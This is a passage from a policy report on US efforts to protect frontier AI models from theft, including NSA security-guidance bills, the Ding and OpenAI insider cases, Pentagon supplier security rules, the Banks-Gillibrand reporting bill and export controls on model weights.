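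President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws and move toward a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53. Wiener said it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to defeat SB 53 in court or persuade Congress to override it. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

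Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted a stricter law the following summer. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Wiener had predicted in February that audits for frontier developers could return under California's next governor.

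On 18 November California published recommendations for new AI legislation, which would include safety and security standards for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). If legislators turn those standards into a required level of protection, California will impose the kind of duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

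## The bill asking the National Security Agency for a security playbook

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have required the NSA to work out how to stop foreign states and other powerful thieves from stealing advanced AI, and to share its advice with AI companies, whereas the state laws put duties on the companies themselves. Representatives Darin LaHood, John Moolenaar, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it in the House as H.R. 3919 on 11 June 2025. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, S. 3202, on 19 November. Both bills had bipartisan sponsors.

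Both bills gave the work to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Paul Nakasone founded the centre in 2023, while he ran the agency and before he joined OpenAI's board. He said in *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* that part of its purpose was to ensure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities".

### What the House bill asked for

The House text of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending "covered AI technologies". These are advanced systems whose theft the NSA's director judges would pose a grave threat to national security. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

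Unlike the thresholds in S. 5616 and SB 1047, this definition depends on what a model can do rather than on computing power. It applies whether or not people outside the company can use the model, so it includes models that a company keeps for its own research. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argued that the theft of unreleased models is the real risk to the country. A company could not tell from the text alone whether the definition covered its model, but this matters little because the bill requires nothing of companies.

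The bill also defined theft broadly, to include taking weights, model designs or core algorithmic insights by hacking, through insiders, from leaking signals or by "exploitation of public interfaces". The last phrase seems to include distillation.

The playbook had to contain five things:

- weaknesses in advanced data centres and at AI developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share
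- the components and knowledge that would most help a thief build such systems
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to hacking
- the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI
- an analysis of what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment.

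The NSA would have had to consider how the hypothetical project would protect weights, vet staff, control access, counter spies and respond to emergencies. Nevo and the Harrises had studied similar questions, but from outside government. The NSA could have answered them using classified knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do, at a tiny fraction of the cost of starting a project. It would also have been free to conclude that no level of security needs the government's involvement. The sponsors added that the question about security levels did not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement.

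The playbook would have had an unclassified part with general guidelines for companies and others. Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could have gone in a classified annex. The NSA would have reported to the intelligence committees after 90 days and again after 270, with a public version of the second report.

To prepare the playbook, the NSA would have reviewed companies' security documents, interviewed experts, held roundtables and visited AI developers' sites. No company would have had to answer questions or allow a visit. The NSA would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that closely fits RAND. The bill exempted these consultations from the law on federal advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. Companies would probably speak more frankly about their weaknesses in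 private, but outsiders could not then know what the companies had asked for in return.

### How the Senate bill differed

S. 3202, which AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, kept the definition of covered technology almost word for word. But it dropped both questions about government involvement and the statement about regulation. That statement had only qualified one of the dropped questions, so removing it would not have given the NSA any power over companies.

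The Senate bill also included model weights, staff vetting and measures against espionage in its advice for defending AI systems generally, while the House bill covered them only under the hypothetical government project. The change would have made the guidance more useful to a company that wanted to improve its security immediately. The Senate bill asked for detailed, unclassified best practices, where the House bill asked only for general guidelines. It also asked for classified material for briefing "service providers", a term it left undefined.

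Some of the smaller changes had the opposite effect. The Senate text limited the NSA's review to "publicly available" company documents, which often omit the most important details, and removed the exemption for private consultations. But it also added sabotage and the AI supply chain to the guidance, and named BIS, CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon as agencies to consult.

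The table compares both bills with the provision that Congress eventually passed.

| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same, with a focus on foreign ones | Nation-state adversaries |
| Threats | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Protection of weights and vetting of staff | Only in the study of a government project | In the guidance itself | Not mentioned |
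| Study of a government-built system | Yes | No | No |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Up to the NSA |

### What Congress enacted

Neither bill received its own vote. As of March 2026, BillTrack50 (2025) listed no action on S. 3202 after its referral to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day it was introduced. Lawmakers instead advanced the idea through the annual bills that authorise intelligence spending.

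Section 411 of the House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2026 was a near-copy of H.R. 3919. It kept the study of a government-built system and the statement about regulation, but extended the deadlines to 180 days and one year. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 10 September 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The House and Senate intelligence committees then negotiated a joint text, which became Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) on 18 December.

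Very little of the playbook survived. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) shows a short amendment that gives the AI Security Center one more function, developing guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by nation-state adversaries. The NSA must identify vulnerabilities, strategies against cyber threats, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary. The amendment does not mention weights, insiders or vetting. A section on cyber threats might not cover an administrator bribed by an adversary, although RAND's experts thought people were the most serious route to a company's insights.

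The NSA may work with companies and researchers and lend them computing resources, but it does not have to consult anyone. It must publish the guidance but may do so at a classified level and choose who receives it. Congress set no deadline. Counting from the date of the defence act, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026 under H.R. 3919's timetable and would be due on 18 December 2026 under S. 3202's.

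The committees did not explain these cuts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* discusses other AI provisions but not this one. Some members may have disliked any study of government-built AI, though that would not explain why the deadlines were removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed H.R. 3919 but did not include Section 6601 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The list did include security rules for AI that the Pentagon buys, so the group presumably thought the guidance was a smaller achievement.

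### The White House's version of the same task

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, a month after the House bill, similarly recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and other appropriate intelligence agencies work with leading American developers to help companies protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The recommendation covers insiders, whom Section 6601 leaves out, but it sets no deadline and doesn't call for a document.

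The plan also called for new technical standards for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Those centres would be for military and intelligence use, so the standards would not by themselves protect a company's research.

The partnerships in Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave this collaboration more substance, so the president's directions to his agencies go further than the law Congress passed. But a later president can cancel the memorandum, unlike Section 6601, which only Congress can repeal.

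### What the NSA has published

The AI Security Center's first guidance, in April 2024, was for operators of national security systems and defence companies that use AI built by others, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems* reported that the guidance did include some advice on protecting weights, such as hardening the interfaces software uses to access them. In May 2025 the centre and its partners issued guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI.

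The NSA has released several more documents since Section 6601 became law. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes guidance from March 2026 on risks in the AI supply chain, including corrupted training data and attacks that extract data from a model. On 30 April, the NSA joined Australian and other agencies in publishing advice on adopting AI agents carefully (NSA, 2026). In June it joined the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in a statement that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk.

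None of these seems to be the guidance on theft by foreign states that the law requires, although the March document overlaps with part of it. The lack of published guidance is only weak evidence that the NSA has done nothing, because it could have given classified guidance to a few companies without announcing it. There is also no deadline, so the NSA isn't late.

### Whether advice is enough

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security" in MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, which also cited Gladstone's findings about weaknesses at AI companies. LaHood told MeriTalk that the Chinese Communist Party was aggressively targeting American AI. S. 3202 authorised no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026), so the centre would have had to do the work with its existing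 staff and money.

The NSA watches foreign hackers, so it may know which of RAND's 38 attack vectors states actually use against AI companies. Knowing this would help a security team decide what to fix first, even if the NSA didn't reveal how it found out. For example, the agency could warn that a particular power component may contain a hidden transmitter that a company might never find by itself.

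However, companies already have a lot of advice. RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 Task Force's draft controls are public, yet the leading companies still seem to be near SL3. Cost and the fear of slowing research probably hold them back more than ignorance does. If managers at OpenAI ignored serious flaws they knew about, as a former researcher told the Harrises, a playbook would not have helped, but a legal duty to fix known flaws might have.

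Secrecy also limits how useful the NSA's advice can be. Foreign hackers can read anything the agency publishes, so its public guidance will tend to repeat what security teams already know. Only people with security clearances can receive the more valuable material. A company's security staff can manage that requirement, but it is harder for research teams with many foreign members.

Guidance can gain legal force later if another law or a contract refers to it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to follow NSA guidance would have to do so. The guidance would still mainly help companies that already want better security.

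### Plans to share intelligence from 2027

In August 2026, eight months after Section 6601 became law, the Senate Intelligence Committee said it had repeatedly heard of a gap in engaging leading AI companies on the risk from foreign spies (*Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The committee wanted faster security clearances for leading AI vendors and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let someone hear a particular secret. It also directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a strategy for briefing companies.

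The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a three-year pilot programme at the AI Security Center for sharing intelligence with AI developers and infrastructure companies. The intelligence could cover break-ins, sabotage and distillation. The NSA would write procedures for removing sources and methods from the intelligence so that more of it was usable. Companies could use it only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity, and the bill would protect what they told the government from public disclosure.

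The pilot would tell companies about current threats, which addresses the weakness of general advice better than the playbook did. But it is open only to companies that serve an intelligence agency or the Pentagon, and the NSA may also require them to have mature security, so a poorly defended startup could miss the warnings it needs most. The NSA could not exclude a company for its political views, which might matter to Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon.

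The senators were careful to avoid regulation. The pilot's sharing arrangements "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. Under a separate section, the centre would run a facility where outside researchers could test models before release, with the companies' consent, and the NSA would offer voluntary security guidance based on the results. The NSA would be directed to draw on resources from Biden's revoked 2023 executive order, so the section's drafters may have reused an old text.

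The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill on 20 July. In its announcement, the committee says the bill would "codify and expand" the centre's role and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats, but doesn't say what the expansion involves.

Both proposals may depend on the annual defence bill, which included the previous intelligence act. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because the two chambers still had to agree on a text and were divided over spending and Iran. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)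 reported that members were also pressing for the bill to include stricter chip export controls.

H.R. 3919, S. 3202 and any unfinished bills for fiscal 2027 will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the Senate's pilot passes before then, the NSA will have 180 days to set it up, so companies might not receive anything from it until mid-2027.

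## Insider threats, congressional inquiries and rules for Pentagon suppliers

Intelligence about foreign hackers is of limited use against an employee who copies files with an ordinary login. This is an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. Criminal law already punishes much of this conduct, and two recent cases show its scope. Members of Congress have also asked companies how they check and monitor their staff, and two senators want to require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report on it.

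### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to the indictment, as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Aschenbrenner cited the case in 2024 as a sign of weak monitoring. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages, covering Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This material could help a rival build the computers that train an AI model, though it does not include a working model.

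Prosecutors said Ding was discussing a job with a Chinese startup by about June 2022, and he founded his own company in China the next year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quoted a document he circulated, which referred to experience with a Google computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

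A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. A later indictment, announced in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial.

The two offences differ in what prosecutors must prove about a foreign government. Theft of trade secrets requires no foreign link. For economic espionage, the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, although that government need not have sponsored it, as Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in a decision reported by Courthouse News. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026.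 He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme, but apparently only after the uploads had ended. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* pointed out that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

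Under this timing rule, an employee who copies files first and looks for a buyer later may be guilty only of theft, even if the eventual buyer is a foreign state.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the standard range for Ding was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Twelve days earlier, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

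Ding is appealing. Meanwhile, the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury, so they can act against a foreign company even when an espionage charge fails.

Existing law was enough to convict Ding of taking technical know-how, which California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws mostly don't cover. But a sentence of under a year is a weak deterrent to someone who hopes to found a company on stolen designs. Trade secret law also punishes the thief without requiring the company to prevent or detect the theft. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, but the uploads had gone on for almost a year.

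### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October.

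Prosecutors charged Alfozan under a wiretap statute with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. He pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

The wiretap charge fits what investigators have made public, because it doesn't require prosecutors to show that the recorder captured a trade secret or that anyone was waiting for the recording. The encryption may make both hard to establish. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, nevertheless announced the arrest as part of protecting American AI from foreign threats, which he called one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the allegations were out of character and that prosecutors had not accused his client of stealing trade secrets or acting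 as a foreign agent, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. A conviction would establish that Alfozan made or attempted an illegal recording, but would not by itself show that he was a spy.

The recorder was meant to capture conversations in the room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. A cap on outgoing network traffic would not have protected those conversations. OpenAI found the device quickly, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how many others a company has missed. A security consultant told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He offered no evidence for that number, and his firm sells security assessments.

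The companies had been preparing for this sort of approach. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners, and to avoid wearing its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Such training helps employees notice an approach, but it does little to stop someone who has already decided to steal.

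Anthropic had a different kind of breach in October. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

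### What members of Congress have asked

On 7 May 2025, the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the theft of AI secrets. Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that China's progress came partly from stealing intellectual property, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's embassy had already called similar findings by another House committee "groundless".

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the witnesses offered two remedies. Nicholas Andersen, a cyber official in Trump's first administration, wanted the government to consider classifying AI companies and cloud providers as critical infrastructure, a category that includes power grids and pipelines. That would let officials examine minimum security requirements. Helen Toner of Georgetown University recommended expanding voluntary cooperation, in which intelligence agencies were already looking for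 unclassified ways to warn companies about incoming attacks. Trump's 2026 memorandum and the Senate's proposed pilot programme at the NSA are both closer to Toner's approach than to Andersen's.

On 29 April 2026 Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. They wanted answers to nine questions by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* show that the senators asked about these subjects, among others:

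- How did the company vet staff, detect insider threats and monitor people with privileged access?
- How many Chinese nationals did it employ, how many had direct or indirect privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and how had that number changed?
- How did it detect Chinese espionage and secure sensitive information about its models?
- How would it notify the government of a security threat?
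- What help from Congress or the government would be useful?

These questions are much more specific than the two that senators asked OpenAI in 2024. Congress would learn more from a figure for how many people can access the model weights than from a general assurance, though the senators asked for that figure only for Chinese nationals. A letter is only a request, and it is unclear how the companies answered. Axios reported that leading AI firms were also giving lawmakers classified briefings, so Banks and Grassley may have learned more in private.

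That July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was behind too. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted that the White House had told agencies to help protect AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework as it had for quantum technology.

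On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna sent letters about the theft of model weights. A week later Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. He wanted the Pentagon to find out what AI companies considered their most sensitive assets, who could access them and where their security programmes fell short. He also asked for a staff briefing on which Pentagon offices handled insider threats and what money or people they lacked.

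Banks cited Ding's January conviction for economic espionage as evidence, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Chhabria had overturned that conviction seven weeks before Banks cited it. The theft still supports Banks's argument about insiders, but the case is now poor evidence that China's government directs them.

Lawmakers may find it harder to get answers. In November Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their work and to coordinate with it on those requests, according to a notice published alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Most of the companies that received the April letters have government contracts. But Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting, and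 committees can issue subpoenas if letters don't get answers.

### Security terms in the fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress can demand more of companies that want Pentagon funding. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which also directed the NSA to write guidance, has two sections on the security of military AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, covering threats such as tampering, data leaks and model extraction. It also required the Pentagon to review its own practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

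U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices, and then to change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow them. The rules cover any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a contract or other agreement. The strictest requirements apply to the systems most attractive to attackers and must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government networks used for intelligence and military command.

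The section protects an unusually broad range of material: the AI system the Pentagon acquires, its source code, weights and training data, and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". A contractor would therefore have to guard algorithmic insights as well as weights. But the section applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires. It would not cover a more powerful model that the company keeps for its own research, except for any methods that model shares with the one the Pentagon acquired.

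The section addresses insiders less explicitly. Its list of subjects includes risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" but does not mention contractors' employees. The list is not exhaustive and includes theft, so the Pentagon could still require suppliers to vet and monitor their staff.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. This is sensible because strict isolation can be very expensive, but it gives every supplier an argument for lighter rules. Suppliers usually know more than the Pentagon about how a rule would affect their research, and they have a reason to exaggerate the delay.

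There is no deadline for the framework or the requirements, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, drew a discouraging comparison with the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which Congress started in the fiscal 2020 defence act and the Pentagon finalised only in the autumn of 2025. Under section 1513, the AI framework should extend existing schemes such as this one where feasible. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to begin on 10 November, and started a review to make compliance less burdensome, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension does not repeal section 1513 but could easily delay its implementation.

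### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. They wanted the Pentagon to know how its largest AI suppliers protect themselves, whether or not it had finished its own framework.

The Vanguard USA (2026) explained that a company would have to meet two tests to be covered. First, it must have, or be seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. Second, it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. A contractor that builds military software on another company's frontier model could therefore be covered even if its own research budget is small. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each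 with four frontier developers. If the $100 million test counts only money actually spent, some of those developers might fall below it.

The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules. Covered contractors would then have to do three things:

- **Describe their security.** They would report their policies on vetting staff, reducing insider threats, controlling access, securing suppliers and preventing theft of or tampering with models and weights. They would submit this with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.
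- **Report material incidents.** These include known or suspected espionage, unauthorised access, theft, exfiltration and sabotage affecting their models.
- **Give urgent notice.** They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the Armed Services committees.

The 72-hour notice grew out of a bill on military AI that Senator Gillibrand had introduced in June. According to her office, the bill would have given contractors 72 hours to report stolen weights and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or concerning behaviour in a model. The same month, Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) took a softer approach, proposing that the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats that contractors would not have to follow.

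| | Section 1513 | S. 5601 | Jackson's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since December 2025 | Bill introduced in September 2026 | Proposed in June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
| Suppliers covered | All that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Those that meet the $100 million and $1 billion tests | Those with access to the AI systems or technical information they work on |
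| What suppliers must do | Follow practices the Pentagon chooses | Report their own practices and incidents | Nothing |
| Notice of a theft | Depends on the framework | Within 72 hours if the risk is acute | None |

S. 5601 would fill a gap in the state laws. If a foreign intelligence service bribed an administrator to copy a frontier model, a covered supplier would almost certainly have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The 90-day recertification would also make it harder to let a safeguard lapse quietly. A company that in January dropped its rule requiring two people to approve access would have to correct its description by April or give the Pentagon a false certification.

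But the bill would set no minimum security standard. A supplier could disclose weak protection and still win the contract if the Pentagon badly wanted its model. Developers that don't sell to the Pentagon would be exempt, which matters because the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it made with eight companies in May 2026. Other bills would require frontier developers to report incidents regardless of who their customers are.

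Collecting the reports would also create a new risk, because the Pentagon would hold regularly updated descriptions of how the leading AI companies defend themselves, which foreign spies would find very useful. Spies have already stolen the government's security clearance files. Congress could reduce the risk by letting companies show the most sensitive details to officials in person rather than send them in writing.

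S. 5601 will expire with this Congress unless it passes, and its sponsors' best chance of passing it soon is probably through the annual defence act. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described bipartisan language for that act under which government AI contractors would report potential insider threats.

### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Banks and some officials in the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. Their concern applies even if few of these employees are disloyal, because China can put pressure on people through relatives who live there, as the Harrises described, and a single person with enough access could copy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

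The companies would struggle without these employees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. If American companies turned Chinese researchers away, some would presumably work for Chinese developers instead. Refusing to hire people because of their nationality would also be illegal.

The Justice Department has already tried focusing on one country, through the China Initiative it launched in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. It charged dozens of professors and professionals, and later dropped some of the cases. The Biden administration closed the programme in February 2022 after critics said it showed bias. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) described a case that continued after the programme closed. A jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric,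 of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven. He received two years in prison. The programme caught real offenders, but it also put people under suspicion whom prosecutors could not prove guilty.

Suspicion of a whole group can make a company less secure. An employee whose relatives in China receive a threatening visit could give the security team valuable warning, but is unlikely to report the visit if they might lose their job for it.

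Nationality, like ancestry, is a crude test for spies. Suppose 2,000 people at a company can copy its weights, and 400 of them are Chinese nationals. If two of the 400 and one of the other 1,600 are spies, a Chinese national is eight times as likely to be a spy as anyone else. Barring all 400 would then remove 398 innocent people and leave one spy in place. If the company instead cut the number of people who can copy weights to 100, chosen without regard to nationality, the expected number of spies among them would fall from three to 0.15, and nobody would have to lose their job.

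The two criminal cases also suggest that controls on access matter more than background checks. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first alleged upload, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. The founder of a company that sells software for detecting insider risks told the Journal that firms tend to verify someone's identity and then trust what they do afterwards. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but his description fits what happened at Google. Tighter limits on who can read and export files would have applied to Ding regardless of his nationality, and would also stop an American employee from stealing files for money.

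The April letters requested a count of Chinese nationals. Congress can learn little about risk from that count unless it also knows what each person can access and how closely the company monitors that access. Nationality does matter legally under export controls, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export. Those rules exempt permanent residents such as Ding, who had been one since 2021.

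## Export controls on model weights

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Until 2025, its AI-related controls were almost entirely on chips and the machines that make them. A company needed a licence to sell China its best training chips, but it was unclear whether selling China a finished model also required one.

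### The ENFORCE Act

On 8 May 2024, Representatives Michael McCaul, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild introduced the ENFORCE Act to settle whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could control transfers of AI systems. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), BIS lacked clear legal authority to do so, and a leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence.

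The *ENFORCE Act*, a 2024 US House bill, would have let the president require licences to export "covered artificial intelligence systems", a term that included model weights. For the first year, the term would have covered systems that posed a serious risk to national security because they could, for example, help people make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control. Adding safeguards would not have exempted a system, since a thief could remove them. The Commerce Department would then have written a permanent definition.

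The bill would also have let the president require Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence before doing work that supported such a system. BIS might have used this power to stop an American researcher from joining a Chinese AI company. This provision came closer than any other in the bill to protecting algorithmic insights, but it would probably not have applied to a foreign researcher who had left an American company and gone home.

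The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), and the bill expired with that Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, argued that it imposed no new restrictions and only confirmed that BIS's authority extended to weights; BIS acted without waiting for that confirmation.

### The diffusion rule

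On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on the spread of AI technology. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a new export category, 4E091, for model weights. The category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. S. 5616 and SB 1047 used the same figure. The rule required a licence to export such weights to any country, but made an exception for companies based in 18 allied or partner countries.

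The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave theft as a reason for the worldwide requirement. It said that sending an advanced model anywhere outside the United States made it more likely that a hostile country would get it, even if the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country. It controlled weights because a model's design is often public, or easier to work out than new weights are to train. It still allowed American companies to store models abroad under strict security conditions, because they may need to do so to serve foreign customers well.

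The rule did not control openly published weights, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). A company could therefore put its best model online, where any foreign government could download it, but needed a licence to send the same weights, unpublished, to a single Indian company. The exemption is reasonable as a measure against theft, because nobody needs to steal a published model, but it is much harder to defend as a measure against misuse.

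The Bureau of Industry and Security set detailed conditions for the data centre operators it approved. Among other things, they had to:

- keep the weights in a listed group of favoured countries, or at a site elsewhere whose owner or operator was based in one of them, but never in China or another country under a US arms embargo
- meet FedRAMP High, the government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year
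- store the weights on devices that no other organisation used
- work out how much data each route to the weights needed to carry for legitimate use, and cap it at that rate
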